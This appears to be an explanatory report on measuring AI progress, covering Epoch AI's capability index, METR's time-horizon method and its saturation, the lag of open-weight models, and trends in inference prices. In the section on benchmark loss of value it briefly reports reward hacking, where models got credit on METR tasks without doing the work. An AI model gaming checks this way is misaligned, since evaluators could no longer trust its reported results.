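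Epoch AI had earlier estimated a pace of 15.5 points a year, up from 8.3 before April 2024, using data to December 2025. The later analysis adds eight more months of models and leaves out those from before 2023. The earlier analysis fitted one line that bent at whichever date gave the best fit, with no jump at the bend. The later one separates reasoning models from the rest and lets their line start higher. Their line starts nearly five points higher in September 2024, and the slope no longer includes that jump.

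The scores also changed. Gemini 3 Pro went from 154.0 to 153.1 and GPT-5.2 from 152.0 to 153.3, which put GPT-5.2 ahead. Meta's Llama 3-70B gained 3.4 points two years after its release. Epoch AI estimates model scores and benchmark difficulties together, so a new result for one model can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty, and with it the score of every other model that took the test. A reader subtracting one score from another should therefore take both from the same version of the list.

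Despite these changes, the published rates are close. The earlier estimate of 15.5 points a year had a 90% interval of 13 to 18, which includes 14. Ho and colleagues put the frontier's pace at 0.55 a year on their original scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 were 0.84 apart on that scale and are 20 points apart on the current one, so 0.55 converts to about 13 points a year. "About 14 points a year" is a reasonable summary, but figures given to a decimal place soon go out of date.

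It is less certain how widely the acceleration applies. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for it in four measures and found it in three, all weighted towards mathematics and programming. Software can check answers in those fields, which makes them well suited to the training methods behind reasoning models. The fourth measure, built from WeirdML, rose at a steady rate, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

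### Anthropic's own index

Anthropic has its own version of ECI, called AECI. METR used it to examine whether AI was speeding up research at the company, in an 11-week review that also covered unreleased models. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable calculations gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged overall that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier pace, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

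Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. This fits METR's warning that Anthropic's slow growth in earlier years could have inflated the higher estimate. In a crude check using Epoch AI's public scores, the frontier rose by 13.7 points in the thirteen months from o1-mini to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, then by 12.2 in the eight months to Claude Fable 5. The rate was about 13 points a year in the first period and 18 in the second, which is 1.4 times as fast. Each of these scores is uncertain by two or three points, so the match with METR's lower figure may be luck.

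METR is less sure about the cause. It ruled out faster growth in training compute and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other factors probably contributed to the gains of late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves, and in informal polls some estimated a speed-up as high as twelvefold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can compare the acceleration with public scores, as above, but they can't verify the 80% estimate.

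### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, combines its benchmark results into another single score, the Intelligence Index. It has changed its tests as models have changed. In 2024 the company's data included MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and ratings from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. By 2026 the data included tests of models carrying out tasks as agents or working in a computer's command line. ECI leaves out ratings like Chatbot Arena's because it needs scores between 0 and 1.

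A score from one version of such an index can't be subtracted from a score in a later version with different tests. To compare models across these years, *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) therefore rebuilds a common scale from 40 of the company's measures, using a method much like Epoch AI's. The rebuilt scale correlates with the company's index at between 0.91 and 0.99, so the statistical method seems to make little difference to the broad ranking when the underlying results are the same. Where ECI and the Intelligence Index disagree, the choice of benchmarks and the way each group runs the models more likely explain the difference.

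The two indexes do disagree about the top models. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Claude Fable 5.2, whereas the two models score about the same on ECI. The indexes also differ on how far cheap models trail stronger ones, as Gringras and Salahshoor showed by comparing such pairs. A claim that depends on a narrow lead or the size of a gap should be checked against both indexes.

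### Whether a point has a fixed size

Every figure in points a year assumes that a point stands for the same amount of capability anywhere on the scale. This assumption is easy to challenge because the spacing in ECI comes from the logistic curve, so on any one benchmark, a rise from 50% to 80% counts as much as a rise from 80% to 94%. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. If the shape of the curve could differ for each benchmark, the scores would determine little beyond the order of the models. Capability has no natural unit we could use to choose between these scales.

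The choice of benchmarks may also explain some of the acceleration since 2024. Researchers design new tests to challenge current models, and since 2024 many of those tests have involved mathematics, programming and long chains of reasoning. If they separate reasoning models more sharply than the old tests separated earlier models, they exaggerate the acceleration. WeirdML's steady rise is consistent with this explanation, but also with Epoch AI's view that training has focused on other skills.

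Epoch AI says its index is linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other quantities need not rise linearly with the index. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. At that rate, a steady gain of 14 points a year corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, about sevenfold each year.

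Comparisons can still be informative without a natural unit. Ho and colleagues concede that no single number can capture what a model can do, but their scores were good predictors of time horizons (R² = 0.85), which are not part of the index. Stretching the scale also doesn't change the order of the models or the date on which the frontier first reached a given level. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model from March 2026, scores 146.3. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level in April 2025, so Nano was eleven months behind the frontier when it came out. Unlike "14 points a year" and "1.9 times faster", this lag doesn't depend on the size of a point.

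### How far open-weight models trail

The same method gives the delay between frontier models and open-weight models, which anyone can download. For each of four leading open-weight models, the table lists the first model of any kind to reach the same score in Epoch AI's September list.

| Open-weight model | Released | ECI | First model at that level | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
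| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 144.8 | o3, April 2025 | 3 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 146.1 | o3, April 2025 | 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4 months |

Epoch AI's earlier list marks the first three models as open-weight. The last row rests on the assumption that the Chinese company Moonshot also published the weights of Kimi K3, as it did for Kimi K2 Thinking.

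These delays are approximate. Kimi K3's ranges from three to seven months across the 90% interval for its score. Small score differences can also affect the delay. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 0.2 points of the Qwen model's score two weeks before o3 passed it. A delay of "some months" is well supported, but the four rows don't show a clear trend.

The true delay may be longer. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks, which would raise their scores by more than their usefulness. Developers of closed models can do the same, and they can choose which results to publish. Epoch AI tries to reduce these distortions by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards.

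### What a score leaves out

An index can hide a model's particular strengths. Ho and colleagues compared the benchmark scores their method predicted with models' actual scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the programming problems of SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. A highly specialised model can have a low ECI and still excel at its speciality. Epoch AI publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with an overall score of 160.

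Epoch AI's index also no longer scores each configuration of a model separately. An older version gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 142.5 with a generous allowance for reasoning and 138.1 without one, a difference equal to almost four months of progress at the frontier. The September 2026 list has only one score per model. Someone who looks up a paper's model there will therefore underestimate its gap to the frontier if the researchers ran it with reasoning off, and most papers don't report that setting.

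ECI also excludes price and speed, and it reveals little about reliability. A model that solves 80% of a benchmark may fail on the same tasks every time or on different ones, which matters a lot to someone deciding whether to check its work. The public frontier includes only models that developers have chosen to release, though Anthropic's internal index covers some unreleased ones.

The largest omission from the index is performance on real work. Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own staff's jobs and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 percentage points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on ECI. None of the models met the standard on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data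 centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

One organisation's tasks show that two models with nearly the same ECI can differ a good deal in a particular job, though they can't establish which model is better at office work in general. Someone with a claim about that job should use the index to decide whether the old test needs repeating and, if so, repeat it on actual tasks from the job.

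## Judging results from tests that models have nearly exhausted

Repeating an old test is useful only if the test is still hard enough for the new model and still grades it correctly. Benchmarks eventually stop meeting these conditions, some within a year or two, and their scores then reflect the benchmark's limits more than the model's ability.

### How a benchmark loses its value

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. If one model gets 194 of 200 questions right and another gets 196, the second may be slightly better or far better, and the test has no harder questions that could show which.

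Test questions can also end up in training data, because developers train models on huge amounts of internet text and many benchmarks are online, sometimes with their answers. A model trained on a question may recall the answer without being able to solve a similar problem. Outsiders can seldom check whether the training data included the test questions, because few developers publish it.

Grading errors distort scores more as models improve. Suppose the software that grades a programming benchmark rejects correct solutions to 8% of the tasks, perhaps because it requires a function name that the task never mentions. This hardly matters when the best model scores 30%. But when a model scores 90%, up to eight of its ten failures per hundred tasks may be grading errors. A score above 92% would be suspicious, because the model may have seen the expected solutions, which would let it pass faulty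 tests that reject other correct solutions.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the grading tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Older scores are still correct records, and large differences, such as the one between GPT-4o and GPT-5, probably reflect mostly real progress, but a lead of two or three points near the top means very little.

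Even careful testers find many faults when they recheck their tasks. When METR revised its main set of tasks in January 2026, it removed 15 of the original 170 and changed another 53, a total of 40%. The usual reasons were a confusing description, a scoring error, or a way for the model to get credit without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking.

A harder test can leave more room for scores to rise, though models may use it up quickly. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects that clients paid for, and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort,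 which is more than 16 times the original record.

The 2.5% was also less informative than it looked, because a project counts only if the finished work is good enough. An agent that does most of the job well scores the same as one that fails at the first step. Agents of different ability can therefore have similar scores near zero, just as they do near 100% on an easy test. Scores are now between 20% and 40%, so the index separates the leading models well.

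### How METR measures a time horizon

A percentage score means little to someone who doesn't know the benchmark. METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, the time a human expert would need to do the task. METR reports it for both a 50% and an 80% chance that the model succeeds.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR begins with self-contained tasks that software can mark as passed or failed, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals, with an average of about five years' experience, to complete them as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable human times, it relies on estimates by experts or on times from its own quality checks. It then runs the model on every task several times and fits a curve to the results:

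probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))).

Here *t* is the length of the task, while *h* and *β* are two numbers that METR fits separately for each model. The curve has the same shape as the one behind ECI, with human working time in place of a benchmark's difficulty. Success is 50% when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* is the slope. Setting the probability to 80% and solving for *t* gives

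80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

In March 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes, but its 80% horizon at only about 70 minutes. Together these imply a shallow slope of about 0.6. The same curve predicts success on 66% of four-hour tasks and 33% of forty-hour tasks, although METR had no task longer than 30 hours to check the second prediction against.

People often misread these numbers. A 12-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the model works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also doesn't mean the model has an even chance of completing every task of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

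The human times also depend on how well the person knows the project. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project could do in two hours. Someone who had worked on the same code for years might need far less time, so a 12-hour horizon might cover less than 12 hours of that person's work.

### How METR ran short of tasks

By late 2025, the best models could complete most of METR's test tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. The interval around the estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model at the time, narrowed, with its upper end falling from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

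The new tasks also changed the results of models that had not changed. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the original GPT-4's fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes. Progress looked faster as a result, with the doubling time of the frontier's horizon since 2023 shortening from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably differed slightly in difficulty from the earlier ones. A quoted horizon therefore needs the version of the task set as well as the model's name. Months after the new set was introduced, METR's own explanations of the measure still gave GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, in line with the old set.

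Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, passed nearly all the tasks in the enlarged set. Aigazine reported METR's first estimate of its 50% horizon as about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to nearly 98. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its calculation, a penalty on steep curves that had made every fitted curve slightly too flat. For a model that passes almost everything, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the mistake had inflated the estimates for the strongest models. The correction cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20% and lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 to about 12 hours.

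In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the corrected interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and explains why it is so wide. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in the set that would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and never solved the other five. Five tasks are too few to determine where a model's success rate drops below half, especially when most of their lengths are guesses.

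Later in March, METR examined how much other reasonable calculations would change the estimate. Every row after the second starts from the corrected figure.

| Calculation | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| First estimate | about 14 h 30 min |
| After the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as solved | about 9 h |
| Adjusting for errors in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
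| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

The third row is odd because the model's record improves but its score falls. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that should have been trivial. The curve has only two adjustable parameters, so fitting those failures flattens the whole curve and moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Without the failures, the curve is steeper, the 50% horizon drops by three hours (a quarter), and the 80% horizon nearly doubles. Since a better record can lower the score this much, the data no longer determine the score reliably.

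The adjustment for task lengths accounts for errors in estimating those lengths. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Tasks with the longest estimated lengths are more likely to have been overestimated than underestimated, which inflates the time horizons of models that can solve them. METR considers the size of this effect very uncertain.

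The private tasks help check for contamination. About 15% of the set is public, and leaving those tasks out changed most models' 50% horizons by 5–10% but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning tasks. On one of them, Opus 4.5 had failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised RE-Bench. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is just good at such optimisation problems. That is plausible, but a handful of tasks still account for almost five hours of the model's twelve-hour horizon.

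On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. Any higher figure from those tasks is best read as "at least 16 hours" and is unsuitable for calculating growth rates or ranking models.

Other groups have had the same problem. *Think Fast* measures time horizons for models that must answer without writing out their reasoning first. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the *Think Fast* tasks, found that the model nearly saturated them, and could only place its 50% horizon between 8 minutes and an hour.

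### METR's update of November 2026

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) focuses on skills that matter for AI research, which its full title describes as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which draws on a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two kinds of new task. Some would take people far longer than anything in the earlier set. Others are open-ended, so success depends on judgment and software can't simply mark the answer.

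The trend continued on the longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Both figures fit the earlier measurements, since a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 that doubled every 3.6 months would reach 40 hours in about August.

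Whether a doubling time of 3.6 months is an acceleration depends on which earlier figure it is compared with. Newsroom America gives four months for METR's original chart, but METR's March 2025 figure was seven months, for the whole period since 2019. The four months match METR's later estimate for models released since 2023, which was 131 days (4.3 months) on the January 2026 tasks. For models released since 2024, the same tasks gave 89 days (2.9 months). The 3.6-month figure lies between these two estimates, so it doesn't show by itself that progress sped up during 2026.

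METR's estimate of the growth rate is less sensitive to errors in task times than its estimates of the horizons are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task really takes twice as long as METR believes, every model's horizon doubles but the time between doublings stays the same.

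An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR's stronger professionals may have attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical expert. Testing this requires data that METR hasn't published.

The same proportional increase in time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier models crossed that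 easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which explains some of the fast growth in those years but not the growth since then.

Time horizons may also become less informative as tasks get longer. METR counts only coherent pieces of work as tasks, so a thousand separate one-hour problems still count as one-hour work. Cotra points out that few months-long software projects are coherent in this way, because a team would split them into parts and work on the parts in parallel. If so, an agent that reliably handles two weeks of work might, with good enough project management, handle much larger projects too, and a one-year horizon would indicate little more ability than a one-month horizon. Cotra doubts that splitting up the work would fully succeed, since people on a project benefit from understanding all of it.

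Models did worse on the tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and had its own researchers score the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The likely reason is how developers train them. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever succeeded, which works best when software can check an answer immediately. It may take months to tell whether a research programme is good, and even then people may disagree.

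Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found a similar weakness on a task with more measurable results. They asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The agents lacked a good idea to try. Vague grading can't explain the shortfall, because software could measure the improvement exactly. These results are early and based on a single technique.

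### Horizons on real work

METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to show how much cleaner. OpenAI and Google have published data on AI performance on their internal research tasks, which Naam converts to time horizons at 80% success. Naam also estimates METR horizons for the same models from their ECI scores. These estimated METR horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's.

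A second comparison uses the strongest model available on 1 September 2026. Naam gives it an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons are about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) supports the core of the objection. When staff gave OpenAI's agents research tasks in October that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help. That suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours. If the working week reported for METR's tasks is also a 50% horizon, that horizon is 13 to 20 times as long. Success rates at OpenAI ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves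 models to users.

The larger ratios are less convincing, because METR never measured a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. Its March figure for Opus 4.6 was about 70 minutes. Extending that to September with a doubling time of 3.6 months gives four and a half hours, and even the fastest of METR's published rates gives about six. The ratios of 33 and 41 imply METR horizons of six to seven hours, which is much closer to METR's trend.

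The 80% mark also exaggerates the difference. Real requests include some that nobody could fulfil, because they are vague, rest on a mistake or need access that the agent doesn't have. Suppose one task in ten is like this. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, a model must then solve 8/9 of the feasible ones, and the formula becomes

80% horizon = h × (1/8)^(1/β).

For a model with the slope of Opus 4.6, impossible tasks would lower the 80% horizon from 70 minutes to about 22, but the 50% horizon only from 12 hours to about 8, even though the model would be just as capable. METR removes impossible tasks from its set when it finds them, but a company's daily work isn't filtered this way. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of its tasks were impossible, so the comparison at 50% is safer.

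The claim that real-world progress is slow is the weakest. OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. On a curve with the slope of Opus 4.6, that means the horizon grew nearly sixfold in seven months, whereas METR's doubling time would predict about fourfold growth. A steeper curve would give a smaller increase, about threefold with a slope of 1. Staff may also have learned which tasks to hand over, or started to hand over harder ones. These figures can't establish a precise growth rate, but they don't look like stagnation. Naam's slower growth at 80% could still reflect persistent failures on some short tasks.

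Naam is right to object to the step from METR's chart to claims about replacing researchers, but METR's horizon was never a forecast of what an employee could delegate. METR itself found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of letting software check it. A model with a one-week horizon on METR's tasks could still fail often at an afternoon's work in a real laboratory. Data like OpenAI's is more useful for judging real work, and METR's trend is useful as evidence of how fast models are improving.

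### Signs that the test is the limit

A lopsided interval around an estimate is one of the easiest signs that a model has nearly exhausted a test. METR's January estimate for GPT-5 was 214 minutes, and its interval ran from the estimate divided by 1.8 to 2.2 times the estimate. For Opus 4.6, the interval ran from the estimate divided by 2.3 to 5.5 times the estimate. The tasks could hardly rule out that Opus 4.6 was much stronger than estimated, though they could rule out that it was much weaker.

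Readers can also compare the score with the hardest items on the test. An estimate near or beyond the length of the longest task comes from the assumed shape of the curve. So does an estimate based on tasks that no person has completed under timed conditions. Headlines often omit qualifiers that appear in the methods section, such as "at least" or "close to saturation".

A test has probably run out of difficult questions if several models tie near the top and other tests clearly separate them. If the tie is at 85% or 90%, it helps to find out whether anyone has read the remaining failures. If different models fail the same questions, and a person who checks them finds correct answers marked wrong, the highest achievable score is below 100% and the models may have reached it. A lower score on new or private questions than on published ones suggests that training data contributed to the result,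 though the RE-Bench case shows that such a gap can have other causes.

The most useful comparison is with people who took the same test under the same rules. A human professional completed every project in the Remote Labor Index, so a model that fails 59% of them can still improve a lot, and the test can still measure that improvement. The same is true of METR's philosophical arguments, which people scored better than the models did. If no one has established what a competent person would score, a result of 90% could mean that the model still makes mistakes or that a tenth of the questions have no right answer.

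## Checking claims about prices and running costs

Test results seldom include the cost of obtaining them, and articles about cost often don't specify the kind of cost. The list price is what a developer charges per token, usually quoted per million input tokens and per million output tokens. The fixed-capability price is the lowest price at which anyone can buy a given level of performance on a given date. The cost per completed task depends on the list price, the number of tokens the model uses and how often it succeeds. Total spending depends on those three factors and on how many tasks people give the model.

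These four quantities can move in opposite directions. Suppose a firm pays $10 per million tokens for a model that uses 20,000 tokens on each task. A year later it switches to a model that costs a fifth as much per token but reasons at length and uses ten times as many tokens. Each task now costs twice as much:

change in cost = 1/5 × 10 = 2.

Suppose also that a small model now matches last year's quality for $1 per million tokens, using 20,000 tokens per task, and that the firm's workload has risen from 1,000 tasks a month to 3,000.

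| Quantity | Last year | This year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price per million tokens | $10 | $2 | one-fifth |
| Cheapest way to match last year's quality, per task | $0.20 | $0.02 | one-tenth |
| Cost per task with the firm's own model | $0.20 | $0.40 | double |
| Monthly spending | $200 | $1,200 | six times |

An article could accurately report any of these changes as "the cost of AI".

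The table assumes that every attempt succeeds. If last year's model succeeded on 30% of attempts and the new one succeeds on 90%, the cost per completed task has fallen from $0.67 to $0.44, even though each attempt now costs twice as much.

### How fast the fixed-capability price falls

The largest estimates of price declines come from Epoch AI, which in 2025 examined several levels of performance on each of six benchmarks. For each level, it listed the successively cheaper models that scored at least as high, then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their prices. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, fell 40-fold a year. Across all benchmarks and levels, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, with a median of 50-fold.

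The 900-fold figure comes from the prices of GPT-4o and three models released over the next seven months that at least matched it on GPQA Diamond. GPT-4o cost $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024, counting three input tokens for every output token. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $6.00 in June, Gemini 1.5 Pro $2.19 in September and Microsoft's small Phi 4 $0.12 in December. The price fell about 62-fold, and the 900-fold figure is what that drop would become if the same pace continued for another five months. That would have brought the price below one cent, while the cheapest model on any of Epoch AI's lists cost seven cents.

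The figure also depends heavily on Phi 4, which qualified only because it matched GPT-4o's score of 53%. Epoch AI's scores on this benchmark have a standard error of about 3 points. If Phi 4 had scored 52%, the next models to qualify would have been DeepSeek-V3 at $0.48 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.18, and the same method would have shown the price falling about 150-fold a year. The slowest falls are based on more evidence. The price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on HumanEval, a programming test, fell about 9-fold a year, an estimate that uses six models over eighteen months.

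The estimated rate of price decline also depends on the starting date. When Epoch AI excluded all prices from before January 2024, the median rose from 50 to 200. Epoch AI attributes this to a recent acceleration and cautions that the fastest falls may not last.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated the cost of running a whole benchmark instead of the price of a token. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted

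log(cost of the run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time,

where the logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. With time in years, the cost of a given score falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year. Their main results use only the best-value models, meaning those that no earlier model beat on both score and cost.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall, best-value models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
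|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as prices falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The programming result is based on only 13 prices, and its interval includes values below 1, which would mean that prices rose.

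They also cite Erol and colleagues (2025), who estimated that the expected cost of one correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on the mathematics test MATH-500 but only 3.23-fold a year on the harder AIME 2024. The choice of test can't fully explain such differences, because Gundlach and colleagues got their highest figure from a mock version of AIME, while Erol and colleagues got their lowest from AIME itself.

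Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their estimates are lower than Epoch AI's: they counted the tokens each model used, covered a later period and had many more models per benchmark. Counting tokens matters most for reasoning models, which Epoch AI left out. For the models it included, Epoch AI found that the cost of running a benchmark fell about as fast as the price per token. Where the two declines differed most, one was 200-fold and the other 400-fold.

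The level of performance probably matters more. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their GPQA Diamond scores, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest group and 1.7-fold in the lowest. Epoch AI sets each level at the score of a model that had just beaten all earlier ones, so its price series start when a capability is new and only one company sells it, which is when prices have the most room to fall. Epoch AI's median of 50 is not far from 31, which suggests that the two teams would roughly agree if they measured the same thing.

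A claim about falling prices needs to state the level of performance it refers to. The price of something only the best model could do last month could plausibly fall by a factor of tens within a year, while the price of something cheap models have done for years may hardly move. A fall by a factor of 5 to 10 is a reasonable average for 2024 and 2025, but that figure is already a year old.

### How much of the fall is technical progress

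Prices can fall because models need less computation, chips get cheaper, or sellers accept smaller profits to compete. Sellers can raise their profit margins again later, so it helps to know how much of a fall came from competition.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate this using open-weight models. Any company can host such a model, so it is hard to charge a large markup, and a fall in price should mostly reflect technical progress. They then divide that fall by the improvement in hardware, assuming that the same computation costs 30% less each year. The last three rows of the table multiply to give the first, apart from rounding. The competition row is the price fall for all best-value models divided by the fall for open-weight ones.

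| Part of the yearly fall | GPQA Diamond | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Better models and software | 3.2 | 3.3 |

Better models and software, which Gundlach and colleagues call algorithmic progress, thus account for a roughly threefold fall a year on both tests. The similar results are reassuring, but the estimates are imprecise, with 90% intervals from about 1.5 to 7 and from 1.4 to 8.

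The threefold figure also depends on selecting the best-value models. With all open-weight models included, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than the fall in hardware costs alone. Gundlach and colleagues reply that developers of the other models were optimising for other things, such as speed. That is reasonable, and a buyer would normally choose a best-value model. But selecting models by their benchmark scores also favours those that happen to do better on the benchmark than on other work, so the saving on a buyer's own tasks may be smaller.

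### Whether the costs of reasoning models persist

Reasoning models improve partly by generating more text, and users pay for that text. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this is a lasting economic burden. Jean-Stanislas Denain summarises and disputes his argument in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026).

Ord argues that reinforcement learning, the training method behind reasoning models, improves them mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but each long output costs money to generate.

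Ord also argues that reinforcement learning brings poor returns by itself. In a chart OpenAI published with its o1 model, using 100 times as much computing power while the model answers raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. Matching the first gain through reinforcement learning would therefore take 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as much computing power. If that is right, further progress will have to come largely from longer outputs, which users will keep paying for.

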